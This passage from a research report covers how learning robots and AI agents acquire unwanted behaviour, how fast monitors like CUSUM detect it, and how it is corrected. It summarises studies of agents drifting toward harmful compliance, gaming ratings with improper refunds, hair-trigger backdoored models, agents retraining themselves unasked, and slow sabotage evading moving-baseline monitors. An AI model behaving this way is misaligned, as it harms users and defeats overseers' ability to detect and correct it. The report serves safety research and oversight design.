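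The figure of 0.15 per cent is weaker evidence for this account than it appears. Ten small steps can't move the weights far, whatever the model learns from them. A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. The fact that ten steps were enough is better evidence. Even so, recombining old abilities can produce something that looks new. When the robot scooped up a block with a dustpan, Generalist AI searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found nothing that closely resembled it.

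The limits should return when a robot has to learn behaviour that its pretraining didn't prepare it for. Physical Intelligence's screw-driving robot and AgiBot's phone-packing fleet both needed practice, although their large models already had a rough version of the skill. A skill that a model has to learn from scratch should take longer. How quickly performance drops as tasks become less familiar is unknown, because Generalist AI chose its tests without regard to what the pretraining data contained.

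If a dangerous behaviour is new to the model, the robot will need many attempts to learn it, and people will have time to notice. But harmful behaviour may already be latent in the model, in which case the robot needs very little information to learn it. For example, pouring bleach into a cup takes the same movements as pouring juice, so a robot that can already pour only has to learn to choose a different bottle.

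Generalist AI saw harmless latent behaviour emerge when some models it had trained only to put one block into one bowl began sorting blocks by colour or category. Nobody had asked for this, and the demonstrations didn't show it. Generalist AI doesn't report any harmful behaviour emerging this way, and pretraining on ordinary work in homes, warehouses and factories probably includes few deliberate attacks. But that work does involve knives, hot pans and cleaning fluids, and ordinary skill with those is enough to injure someone.

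The objection is therefore strong for harms that need only everyday skills, which probably include most household accidents, but weaker for harms that need unusual precision or expertise, which a robot would still have to practise. Before release, developers could find out which group a behaviour belongs to by trying to teach it, for example by showing a robot in an empty test room how to pour from a bleach bottle filled with water. The amount of teaching the robot needs would indicate how much warning supervisors can expect, although the test covers only the behaviours that developers think to try.

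## How unwanted behaviour is learned and how suddenly it appears

Behaviour can change gradually, which gives supervisors the most warning, but it can also change abruptly after months of stability or after a single update. Researchers have produced all three patterns in language models, but mostly under conditions that make it hard to tell how common each is.

### Gradual drift

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve themselves and coined the word "misevolution" for cases in which the improvement leads to harm. They examined four parts of an agent that can change: its model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to complete a task).

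The clearest drift came from training that changed a model's weights. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding tasks for itself and practises solving them. Shao and colleagues ran 200 steps of this training on two models with 7 billion weights each, and every ten steps they tested the models on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell during the run, even though the invented tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues describe the decline as cumulative, although the smooth curve they drew through the measurements would make a sudden drop look more gradual than it was.

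This probably happened because the training rewarded only correct code, so nothing preserved the habit of refusing. The damage was also hard to repair. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its level before the self-training. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on tasks it had recently failed, began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

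People get warning of this kind of drift only if they measure the behaviour that is drifting. Cursor's engineers noticed Composer's growing habit of asking needless questions because they were tracking how often it edited code.

### Robots that improve while losing a safety skill

Catastrophic forgetting can remove a skill that protects people even while a robot's average performance improves. Skills that rarely appear in the recent training data are most at risk.

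Suppose a kitchen robot performs 1,000 actions a day, and once a day somebody's hand gets in the way. At first the robot completes 90 per cent of its ordinary actions and pauses for a hand 99 per cent of the time. After a month of practice, it completes 95 per cent of ordinary actions but pauses for a hand only half the time. Its overall success rate still rises from 90 to about 95 per cent, because pausing less often for hands lowers the rate by only about 0.05 percentage points. But the robot now fails to pause for a hand once every two days on average, up from once every 100 days.

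Simulations show a similar effect. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested CPO, an algorithm that maximises reward while trying to keep safety violations below a limit. When a robot arm switched from a tap to a button, its safety violations spiked even as it earned more reward. Safe EWC, an algorithm that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, avoided the spike, but probably by sacrificing some performance. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) had found that CPO forgot more than an algorithm designed to remember earlier tasks. A method that keeps a robot safe during one task may therefore not keep it safe when the task changes.

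Preventing forgetting in general is not enough either. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a review of robots that improve themselves, cites research in which less forgetting did not reliably preserve safety, and heavier penalties for violations could reduce success at the task. In robot experiments it describes, a combined method reduced forgetting and kept violations under control on average. An average could still hide a failure as rare as the one in the kitchen. Nguyen and colleagues propose measuring losses of safety separately, with a "safety-regression rate" alongside the general forgetting rate.

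Larger models may be less vulnerable. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found that large pretrained robot models forget much less than small policies trained from scratch, and that much of the relevant knowledge remains inside the network even when performance on an old task falls. But the model that Zhu and colleagues trained on one real task after another was also large and pretrained, and it forgot severely. They cite other work in which such models avoided severe forgetting by learning from their own attempts instead of from demonstrations, so the training method probably matters as well as the size. Knowledge that survives inside the network should make a lost skill quicker to restore, but the robot still won't stop for the hand until someone restores that skill.

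### Long stability, then collapse

Behaviour can also change suddenly when its cause has been building up for a long time. Suppose a warehouse robot always takes the route with the highest predicted reward. It rates the path around a walkway at 10 and the path across it at 5, and each day's experience raises the second rating by 0.1. For 50 days the robot goes around, and nobody watching can see a difference. On day 51 the path across reaches 10.1, and the robot starts to cut through the people on the walkway.

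Shao and colleagues saw such an abrupt change in a simulated customer-service agent. Its weights stayed fixed, but its software saved past cases with the customers' ratings and put relevant cases into the context window. Over 100 rounds of conversation, the researchers gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

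In this case a single event may have been enough to cause the unwanted behaviour, with nothing building up beforehand. But this was only one run with few tests, so the researchers could have missed an earlier decline. An agent that mishandles one request in ten still has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten tests in a row.

Other experiments confirm that memories can change behaviour this much. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 case histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, and gave them to seven leading models of 2025. On average the models took a harmful shortcut in 71.8 per cent of cases, and they never did so without the histories. In one case, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned good ratings told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The histories were designed to mislead, so the figure measures how readily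 models copy a bad precedent, not how often real users create one.

Ordinary work can also make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. One coding agent initially refused 99.4 per cent of requests for malicious code. It then spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saving the strategies that worked. With those strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4 per cent. Telling it to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

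A tool that an agent writes for itself can be harmful for a long time before anyone notices. In 25 tests, agents first got a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and could save a tool for it. They then got a similar task with a trap, such as an archive that would overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of these second tasks, because either the tool or the way they used it was insecure. When the tool was at fault, the problem began in the first task, although nothing went wrong there.

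Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the most cautious model refused only 7.3 per cent of them. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that to 69 per cent.

Workflows can also become less safe without any single step looking dangerous. Software that optimised an agent for coding tasks settled on a workflow that generated three answers and picked the best. The agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, partly because the selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and harmful answers often had more detail. The researchers tested the agent only before and after the optimisation, so it is unknown whether its safety declined gradually or all at once.

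### The X-15 and its self-adjusting controller

A 1967 aircraft accident shows how little time may remain once a hidden problem becomes visible. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built had a controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gain. The gain determined how far the control surfaces moved when the plane's rotation differed from what the pilot had commanded. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, explains that the controller raised the gain while the plane was stable and lowered it at the first signs of instability.

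Looseness in the X-15's mechanical controls interfered with its automatic gain adjustment. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the gain rose to its maximum in the thin air at high altitude. It should have fallen as the plane descended, because thicker air made the control surfaces more effective, but the looseness delayed the drop. The gain could therefore be too high without visible effect until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack and the controls began to shake. Engineers found this problem on the ground and reduced it before the first flight, but on two flights a related problem made the plane's roll briefly uncontrollable.

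On 15 November 1967, the controller began to oscillate as the pilot, Michael Adams, came out of a spin. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The X-15 drops from its carrier aircraft |
| 10:31:07 | Electrical arcing from an experiment on board disturbs the plane's systems |
| 10:33:05 | Adams switches to manual control of the small steering rockets |
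| 10:33:39 | Adams reports that the plane feels "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The plane leaves the spin in an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they can move |
| 10:34:54 | The plane begins to break up |

Adams therefore had 17 seconds to stop the oscillation. The plane was falling at about 800 metres a second and, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, subjecting him to more than 15 times the force of gravity. He died in the crash.

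The MH-96 adaptive controller was one of several causes. The experiment that caused the arcing had not been required to pass environmental tests. The main attitude display had two modes, which Adams may have confused. The control room had no display of the plane's heading, and a controller there told Adams that the flight was in "real good shape" while the plane was turning sideways. The official investigation blamed distraction, misread instruments and possibly vertigo for the loss of heading, and the MH-96 for the break-up.

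The crash had several causes, and there were earlier chances to prevent it. Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have avoided the oscillation if he had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, 92 seconds before the oscillation started. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when there were clear signs of malfunction. The first clear sign came 3 minutes and 47 seconds before the break-up.

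In a computer reconstruction by Dydek and colleagues, a modern adaptive controller handled a failure that the MH-96 could not. This suggests that the fault lay in the MH-96's design rather than in self-adjustment itself, although the reconstruction did not reproduce the pilot's recovery from the spin. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The MH-96 changed only a few numbers by a fixed rule, so it was closer to the box-carrying humanoid than to a robot that learns new tasks. A system that learns more freely could fail in ways its engineers have had less chance to study.

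### A single harmless update

The fastest possible change to a model is one gradient step. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that one such step on harmless data can make a model start to misbehave, even if it had passed every black-box test, meaning every test that checks only its outputs and not its weights.

The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce identical behaviour. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 1, it returns its input unchanged. With weights of 10 and 0.1, it does exactly the same, so no black-box test can tell the two networks apart. But a gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the other one. Suppose both networks take a step on the same example, with an input of 1, and the step size times the slope of the error is 0.01. The results are

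(1 − 0.01 × 1) × (1 − 0.01 × 1) = 0.98

(10 − 0.01 × 0.1) × (0.1 − 0.01 × 10) = 0

The first network has hardly changed, while the second now returns zero for every input. A large network has so many weights that someone can arrange them so that one update makes it give a chosen forbidden answer. The more spare weights the network has, the more forbidden answers someone can hide this way.

To show that this works in real language models, Bakman and colleagues trained two of them, with 3 and 7 billion weights, to behave well with their current weights but badly after one gradient step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. The smaller model gave safe answers to 95.4 per cent of the harmful requests in a standard test before the step and 8.5 per cent after it. Versions trained in the same way for other faults began to answer trivia questions dishonestly, or to reveal private facts they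 had seemed to have forgotten.

This proves that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them, as Bakman and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison with unmodified models is mildly reassuring. After a single step, the unmodified 3-billion-weight model remained about as safe as before, and the unmodified 7-billion-weight model lost at most 6.6 points on any safety test. The hidden trigger was also fairly specific. A step on mathematics problems barely affected the altered models, and the method failed when the researchers made the step ten times smaller than in the main experiment.

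Less extreme versions may be more common. Bakman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xie and colleagues in which overtraining a model on only ten harmless examples could break its safety training. Someone could also build a hair-trigger model deliberately. A company might download the model for free, test it thoroughly, and then trigger the hidden behaviour by letting it learn from customers. Adding questions to a published test would not reliably expose that behaviour, because the designer could train the model to pass those too.

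### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often given as the standard example of an AI system that learned bad behaviour from its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours Tay was posting racist messages, and BBC's *Tay* reports that Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* says it had posted more than 96,000 tweets by then, or over one a second. Microsoft apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

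It is unclear how much of this Tay had learned. Tay would repeat whatever users asked it to, and some of its worst tweets were repetitions of this kind. Repeating a slur on request doesn't necessarily change a bot, and it may not use the slur with the next user. But eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes a progression from parroting users to generating offensive messages of its own. That could be learning, although a fixed model trained on internet conversations can also produce offensive replies when users provoke it.

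If Microsoft built Tay to repeat what users told it, the problem began at release, and a tester could have found the fault beforehand by asking Tay to repeat an insult. If Tay picked up the behaviour from its users, the problem began later, and no test before release could have found it. Either way, the correction came too late, because users had already copied the tweets. The case is good evidence of how quickly a hostile crowd can find a weakness in a public system, but it doesn't reliably show how quickly a model learns.

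### Could an agent's goals change?

An agent might also come to pursue different goals from those its developers tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests three ways this could happen to language-model agents that keep learning. The essay argues that they are plausible but does not measure how often they occur.

The first is uncontrolled generalisation. Before release, developers choose training tasks carefully and can remove any that reward bad behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent rewarded for sales might similarly become more manipulative in general. In earlier experiments, language models trained to write insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Developers may not control when training happens either. Irregular's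 *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes experiments in which coding agents retrained and replaced their own underlying model without being asked.

Agents might also revise their goals by reflecting on them. An agent that has the goals of being helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and might decide that one always comes first. It might also replace many separate values with one simple principle, as some people do when they become utilitarians and judge every act by its effect on total welfare. The results could be admirable or terrible. A chatbot without memory loses such conclusions when the conversation ends, but an agent that saves them could behave differently from then on.

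One objection is that an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worth having. The essay argues that planning often involves questioning smaller goals, so the agent will have a habit of questioning, though this habit might not extend to its most basic goals. However, developers may encourage deeper reflection because they hope that values an agent has examined will be more stable.

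The third possibility is that goals spread between agents through shared memories or shared weight updates. The essay draws on Alex Mallen's argument that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent with such goals has a reason to pass them on. There is some evidence of an indirect version, in which some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that recreate the persona in other conversations. An agent with a shared memory wouldn't need a person's help to spread its goals.

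The essay also gives reasons for optimism. Character training, which aims to give a model stable values, may improve, and developers could repeat a little of it each day before they redeploy a model that has been learning. They could also limit how much an agent may change from the version they tested. If agents store what they learn as text, other models can check the notes for worrying changes. Fast learning could help with correction too, because a developer who sees an agent misbehave in a new situation could quickly teach it what to do instead.

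According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents whose learning is both unlimited and unreadable, but open-source developers will probably do so once the technology is widespread. A drawback of text memories is that they are easy to copy, so an agent that kept everything it had learned in text files could start new copies of itself without stealing any weights.

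## How long it takes to notice a change in behaviour

If a robot goes from dropping one object in a hundred to dropping two, a person watching it won't see a difference. To notice the change, someone has to count the drops and decide when there are too many to be chance. How long that takes depends on how often the robot acts, how much the new behaviour differs from the old, and how many false alarms people will tolerate.

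### Counting failures

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The usual method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954 and factories still use for quality control. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the method in general form. For the robot that drops things, it works like this:

1. An engineer chooses the normal failure rate, 1 per cent, and a higher rate worth detecting, 2 per cent.
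2. After each attempt, the computer divides the probability of the result at the higher rate by its probability at the normal rate and takes the natural logarithm. A failure scores ln(0.02/0.01), or about +0.69. A success scores ln(0.98/0.99), or about −0.01.
3. The computer adds the score to a running total, which can't fall below zero: *W* = max(0, previous *W* + score).
4. When *W* reaches a threshold, the computer raises an alarm.

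If the total is zero when the robot drops something, the total rises to 0.69. Thirty successes bring it down to 0.39, a second drop raises it to 1.08, and 107 more successes return it to zero. Without the floor at zero, a robot would have a large negative total after a year of good work and would have to fail many times before the alarm went off.

While the robot fails 1 per cent of the time, the total drifts down and keeps returning to zero. At 2 per cent it drifts up. The average rise per attempt after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new behaviour and the old:

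*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the old failure rate and *q* the new one. *D* grows as the two rates move apart. If γ is the average number of attempts between false alarms, a threshold of ln γ is high enough, and the total takes about this many attempts to reach it:

detection delay ≈ ln(γ) / *D*

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged methods of detecting a change by their average delay in the worst case. He proved that no method can do better than CUSUM by this standard in the limit where false alarms become very rare. George Moustakides showed in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same standard, not only in that limit.

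For a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, *D* is about 0.0039. With one false alarm per 100,000 attempts, ln γ is 11.5. Dividing this by *D* gives a detection time of about 2,900 attempts, or 16 hours for an arm making 180 attempts an hour. At the same rate, it would take 58 hours to detect a rise to 1.5 per cent. A rise to 50 per cent would be detected in about 7 attempts.

The last figure assumes that the engineer set the method to look for a 50 per cent failure rate. If it had been set to look for 2 per cent, the alarm would take about 34 attempts. The opposite mistake is worse, because a monitor set to look for 50 per cent would hardly ever react to a rise to 2 per cent. Engineers who don't know what failure rate to expect can run several monitors with different settings at once, but this causes more false alarms.

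The formula is approximate, and it overestimates the delay for a change this small because a threshold of ln γ is stricter than necessary. With a threshold that gives exactly one false alarm per 100,000 attempts, the delay falls to roughly 1,200 attempts, or seven hours. The formula also assumes ideal conditions, in which somebody records every result correctly, the normal failure rate is known, and attempts are independent. Real failures come in clusters, for example when a tray is greasy all morning.

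### One robot and a hundred

A hundred robots with the same change in behaviour together make 18,000 attempts an hour. They would also produce a hundred times as many false alarms a week as one robot, so to keep the weekly number the same, the company can allow only one per 10 million attempts. That raises ln γ from 11.5 to 16.1. Detection then takes about 4,100 attempts, which the fleet makes in 14 minutes.

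The alarm comes far sooner for the fleet than for the single arm, but the fleet doesn't cause fewer extra failures before it. When there is one extra failure per 100 attempts, the single arm causes about 29 extra failures before the alarm and the fleet about 41. Less cautious thresholds would lower both figures, but the fleet's would still be higher.

Pooling the data helps only if the robots share the change. If one robot in a hundred gets worse, the failure rate of the whole fleet rises from 1 to 1.01 per cent, which is very hard to see:

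| What changed | What the company monitors | Time to alarm | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm working alone | Its own results | 16 hours | 29 |
| All of 100 arms | Pooled results | 14 minutes | 41 |
| One of 100 arms | Pooled results | 74 days | 3,200 |
| One of 100 arms | Each arm's own results | 23 hours | 41 |

A company needs a separate record for each robot if its robots learn separately, each from its own household. If the robots share one policy, the company also needs a pooled record.

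Forty-one failures may be acceptable if each is a broken glass. But counting failures can never satisfy the timing condition when each one is an injury, because the first irreversible harm comes long before the alarm. The company would instead have to count something more frequent and less harmful, such as emergency stops or how often an arm passes within 20 centimetres of a person.

### Checking takes longer than learning

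Physical Intelligence's robot learned to plug in a network cable from 15 minutes of practice data, or 45 attempts at 180 an hour. Suppose that much practice raises a robot's success rate from 80 to 90 per cent. To confirm the improvement by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and a 20 per cent risk of missing a real difference), testers need about 200 attempts each with the old and new policies, which takes more than two hours.

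Safety tests take longer because the failures they look for are rarer. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, which takes 17 hours. If one attempt fails, they need about 4,700 in total. AgiBot's 96 phone-packing robots could make the 3,000 attempts in about two hours.

Testers can detect a change sooner by staging the dangerous situation, though only for dangers that somebody has thought of. When the kitchen robot's rate of failing to pause for a hand rises from 1 to 50 per cent, CUSUM can detect the change in about 7 encounters. If a person's hand gets in the way once a day, that takes a week, during which the robot will fail to pause three or four times. With a rubber hand and 20-second trials, it takes less than three minutes.

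### Detectors that raise an alarm during an attempt

Counting failures can't prevent the one in progress, which requires a monitor that raises an alarm while the robot is still moving. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 150 ways of judging what a robot does, and found that the fewer resources a verdict takes and the earlier it comes, the less it reveals about the task. A person can judge the task itself, but watching the robot takes a lot of their time. Measuring the policy's own uncertainty takes almost no resources, but that uncertainty is only indirectly related to whether the robot has completed the task, such as opening a jar.

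Most robot policies plan a short run of movements, carry out the first few and plan again. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, describes a monitor that compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, because a robot whose plans keep changing is often about to fail. A robot can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for instance by standing still, so the monitor includes a model that uses camera images to assess whether the task is progressing. The monitor needs no recordings of failures for training.

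Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, used recordings of failures to train a monitor made of two networks. One estimates from the camera images how likely the current attempt is to fail, and the other predicts how that estimate will change if the robot makes its planned movements. Either network can raise the alarm. On a real two-armed robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes, the monitor's balanced accuracy averaged 80 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The researchers let the robot carry on after each alarm, so the experiment did not measure how many failures an automatic stop would have prevented.

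The timing figures come from simulation and rely on a language model's estimates of when each failure began. With a policy called OpenVLA, the monitor flagged about 61 of 75 failures. On average, its alarm came before the failure began by 8 per cent of the attempt's length, or 1.6 seconds in a 20-second attempt, which is enough time for an arm to brake. But the reported accuracy implies false alarms in about 27 per cent of successful attempts, so an arm making 180 mostly successful attempts an hour would stop unnecessarily nearly 50 times. With another policy, the false-alarm rate was about 5 per cent.

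Other methods in the comparison balanced accuracy and speed less well. One flagged nearly every failure and did so earlier, but it also flagged about 93 per cent of successful attempts. Another had a higher balanced accuracy on OpenVLA than Liu and colleagues' monitor, but raised its alarms almost half an attempt too late.

Part of the difficulty is that earlier detectors were often trained to treat a whole recording as a failure if it ended in one, including the minutes when the robot was doing fine. For *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) had people mark the moment things went wrong, but only in the 15 per cent of training recordings about which the detector was least certain. The detector uses the policy's internal numbers before each movement. On new tasks, it gave a failing moment a higher failure score than a normal one about 90 per cent of the time for one policy, but at most 67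 per cent of the time for OpenVLA. One policy kept repeating a failed grasp, another swung about and OpenVLA tended to freeze. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combined two signals to handle such differences, because the one that worked well on jerky movements was weaker on robots stuck in a loop.

These detectors have two larger weaknesses when used on a robot that learns. First, they detect failure at the task, so they can miss a harmful habit that doesn't stop the robot from succeeding. They would probably miss a robot that has learned to drag a cable across the operator's hand before connecting it perfectly. Second, they are trained on a particular policy doing particular tasks, and can be less accurate on others. When Liu and colleagues trained their monitor on one policy and used it on OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy fell from 77 to 68 per cent. It fell by a similar amount on tasks the monitor hadn't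 been trained on. An update will usually change a policy less than replacing it would, but a long series of updates might change it as much.

### Monitoring language models

Software produces far more data than robots, which should make changes easier to find. Yao Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends that companies use factory monitoring methods to track measures such as refusals and invented facts, and link the alarms to human review or to switching off a feature. Xie warns that the classical theory behind these methods doesn't fit conversations well, because each message depends on the earlier ones and users adapt to the answers.

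Detection can be much slower than the formula's minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured how many tokens a language model produces between the start of an invented claim and the alarm. The measurements available for each token gave an estimated *D* of 3.5, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. That false-alarm rate is lenient, because the average answer was only about 120 tokens long. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of the invented claims and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. With the misses included, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin traced most of the gap to the detectors' scores, which captured less than a quarter of the information in the measurements.

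Slow decline within a conversation is even harder to notice. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested monitoring rules developed on one model in dialogues with two others. A CUSUM rule caught 6 of 18 deteriorating dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other within 33 turns. A simpler rule caught 11 and 16 respectively, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable dialogues. In another part of the study, the decline began with the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a baseline.

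Monitors do better when they can follow many separate questions. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a monitor flagged every harmful shift in replayed test data within 5,000 questions, and no harmless ones. Cursor's autocomplete handles that many requests in about a second, while a company with 50 programmers who each ask an agent 20 things a day would need five days. The study also found that the system had to be recalibrated when the model was replaced. Its miss rate was 9.9 per cent when calibrated on fresh data from the new model, just under the 10 per cent target, but 16.4 per cent when calibrated on data from the old one. Engineers who update a model every few hours would have to recalibrate on fresh data each time, or accept that their error rates may have changed.

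### A baseline that moves

CUSUM needs a fixed baseline for normal behaviour, but a system that learns is supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) studied this problem with five simulated language-model agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The right answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A monitor that took its baseline from the early rounds soon raised repeated false alarms, while one that used the latest 200 rounds did not.

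Helm and colleagues then made one agent answer with a meaningless phrase up to 75 per cent of the time. When this change took place over 10 rounds, the monitor with the moving baseline detected it at once. When it took 800 rounds, the baseline shifted with the agent's behaviour and the monitor mostly failed to flag it, while the other agents became less accurate and did not recover. The researchers conjecture that every monitor involves this trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow sabotage.

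A monitor that tracks behaviour as a whole may miss gradual changes if its baseline moves as the system learns. A company can avoid much of this problem by separately measuring the few things that learning should never change. A kitchen robot may get faster at chopping every week, so its speed needs a moving baseline, but how reliably it pauses for hands can be measured against a fixed one. A fixed baseline would also reveal that a chatbot was becoming slightly more reassuring about symptoms every day, if the company had thought to measure reassurance.

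### Tests on each version and reports from users

Companies that update in steps can test every new checkpoint, as Cursor did with Composer before each release. But a gradual decline can go unnoticed if each version looks about as good as the last. Suppose a test suite has 1,000 tasks, the model passes about 90 per cent, and each update lowers its score by half a percentage point. Chance alone moves the difference between two versions by more than a point, so comparing each version only with the previous one would not reliably reveal the decline. After 20 updates, or about four days at Composer's pace, the model would have lost 10 points. The company would notice this loss if it also compared each version with the original release.

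Frequent tests also produce frequent false alarms. Engineers who test 33 versions a week with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would investigate one or two harmless updates every week. They might then raise the alarm threshold or stop taking the alarms seriously.

User reports can reveal faults that no test covers, but they are slow when few people report. In the example of 1,000 household robots with a careless grip, the fleet breaks one extra glass every five hours. If one owner in 20 reports a broken glass, and the company needs five reports to see a pattern, the robots will break about 100 extra glasses first. That takes about three weeks, whereas the earlier calculation allowed 48 hours for both noticing and fixing the fault. Owners also break glasses themselves and report robots for ordinary accidents, so the pattern may take longer to notice.

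### When evaluations expire

Oxford AIGI, a research group on AI governance, argues in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that safety tests go out of date if a system keeps learning, because they describe only the weights that were tested, and later learning can overwrite the safety training stored in those weights. The essay imagines a coding assistant whose users object when it refuses a request. Most of them have a good reason, so the assistant learns to give in when people object. Over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, even though no one has attacked it, and the original test of its refusals no longer describes the model in use.

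Developers can look for changes in behaviour by repeating their tests. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk about models that keep learning, Stephanie Chan objects that current evaluations cost too much to run continually and that a model repeatedly given the same tests may adapt to them. Testers can partly prevent this adaptation by copying the current weights, switching learning off in the copy and keeping the test sessions out of the training data. The model then can't learn from the tests directly, although developers who release only the versions that pass will still be selecting for whatever passes. Testing a copy doesn't remove the delay, so the result of a 17-hour test describes the system as it was 17 hours earlier.

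Behaviour doesn't have to change steadily, although the essay's description of such an evaluation as having a "half-life" suggests that it does. A model may learn new programming libraries for months and still refuse dangerous requests exactly as before. It may also change abruptly, as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did by round 60. Bakman and colleagues' models changed after only one gradient step. No fixed interval between tests is therefore safe in every case.

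Oxford AIGI applies the argument only to learning that changes a model's weights, but Shao and colleagues' coding agent shows that saved notes can also make a test outdated.

Some test results should stay valid for longer. Evaluators can test the learning procedure instead of the latest version of the system, as Lyft did with its matching algorithm. For instance, they can try to teach the system bad habits and measure how much effort it takes. Chan suggests testing rules that should hold however much the system learns, such as that a driverless car should obey traffic laws equally well by day and by night, even if the laws change. Nguyen and colleagues recommend tracking how a humanoid's behaviour develops over time, but found no standard benchmark for doing so.

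Oxford AIGI proposes checking the model's internals. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, a computer could check those after every update, without running thousands of test questions. The check might also detect the mechanism weakening while the model still refused everything it should. Chan points out that simple detectors trained on a network's internal activity already perform about as well as language models that screen text, using a fraction of the computing power.

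But researchers developed these tools for networks that don't change. After enough updates, the same feature might do a different job, and finding it intact would then be falsely reassuring. Oxford AIGI acknowledges that there are no mature methods yet for following features through learning, and Chan expects that internal detectors won't be enough on their own. Neither says how long such a check would take to detect a change in a model that is learning, so nobody can yet say how much sooner it would do so than an ordinary test.

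## How long it takes to stop or undo learned behaviour

A robot arm can stop within half a second of an alarm, but removing what it has learned can take days. People therefore usually stop the system first and work on a lasting repair afterwards.

The table lists the main corrections, roughly from fastest to slowest. Each time starts at the decision to act, except the recall time, which starts at the announcement.

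| Correction | Time | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Protective stop of a small robot arm | 0.2 to 0.5 seconds | The habit that made the stop necessary |
| Deleting a saved note | Seconds, once someone has found it | Copies of the note |
| Halting a model's output | 35 seconds in OpenAI's research systems | The model's weights |
| Pausing a service | The same day for Waymo's freeway rides | The fault |
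| Rollback | From under a minute for a robot to about 24 hours for ChatGPT | The data and rewards that taught the behaviour |
| Unlearning | Minutes of computing, plus testing | Often the behaviour itself, in hidden form |
| Retraining | About 8 hours of computing for a small robot model, plus testing | Whatever harmful data the engineers missed |
| Physical recall | More than 18 months for many cars | Machines that owners never bring in |

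### Stopping a robot arm

On an industrial robot, a person triggers an emergency stop, while a sensor or monitor triggers a protective stop. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on so that the machine can hold its position.

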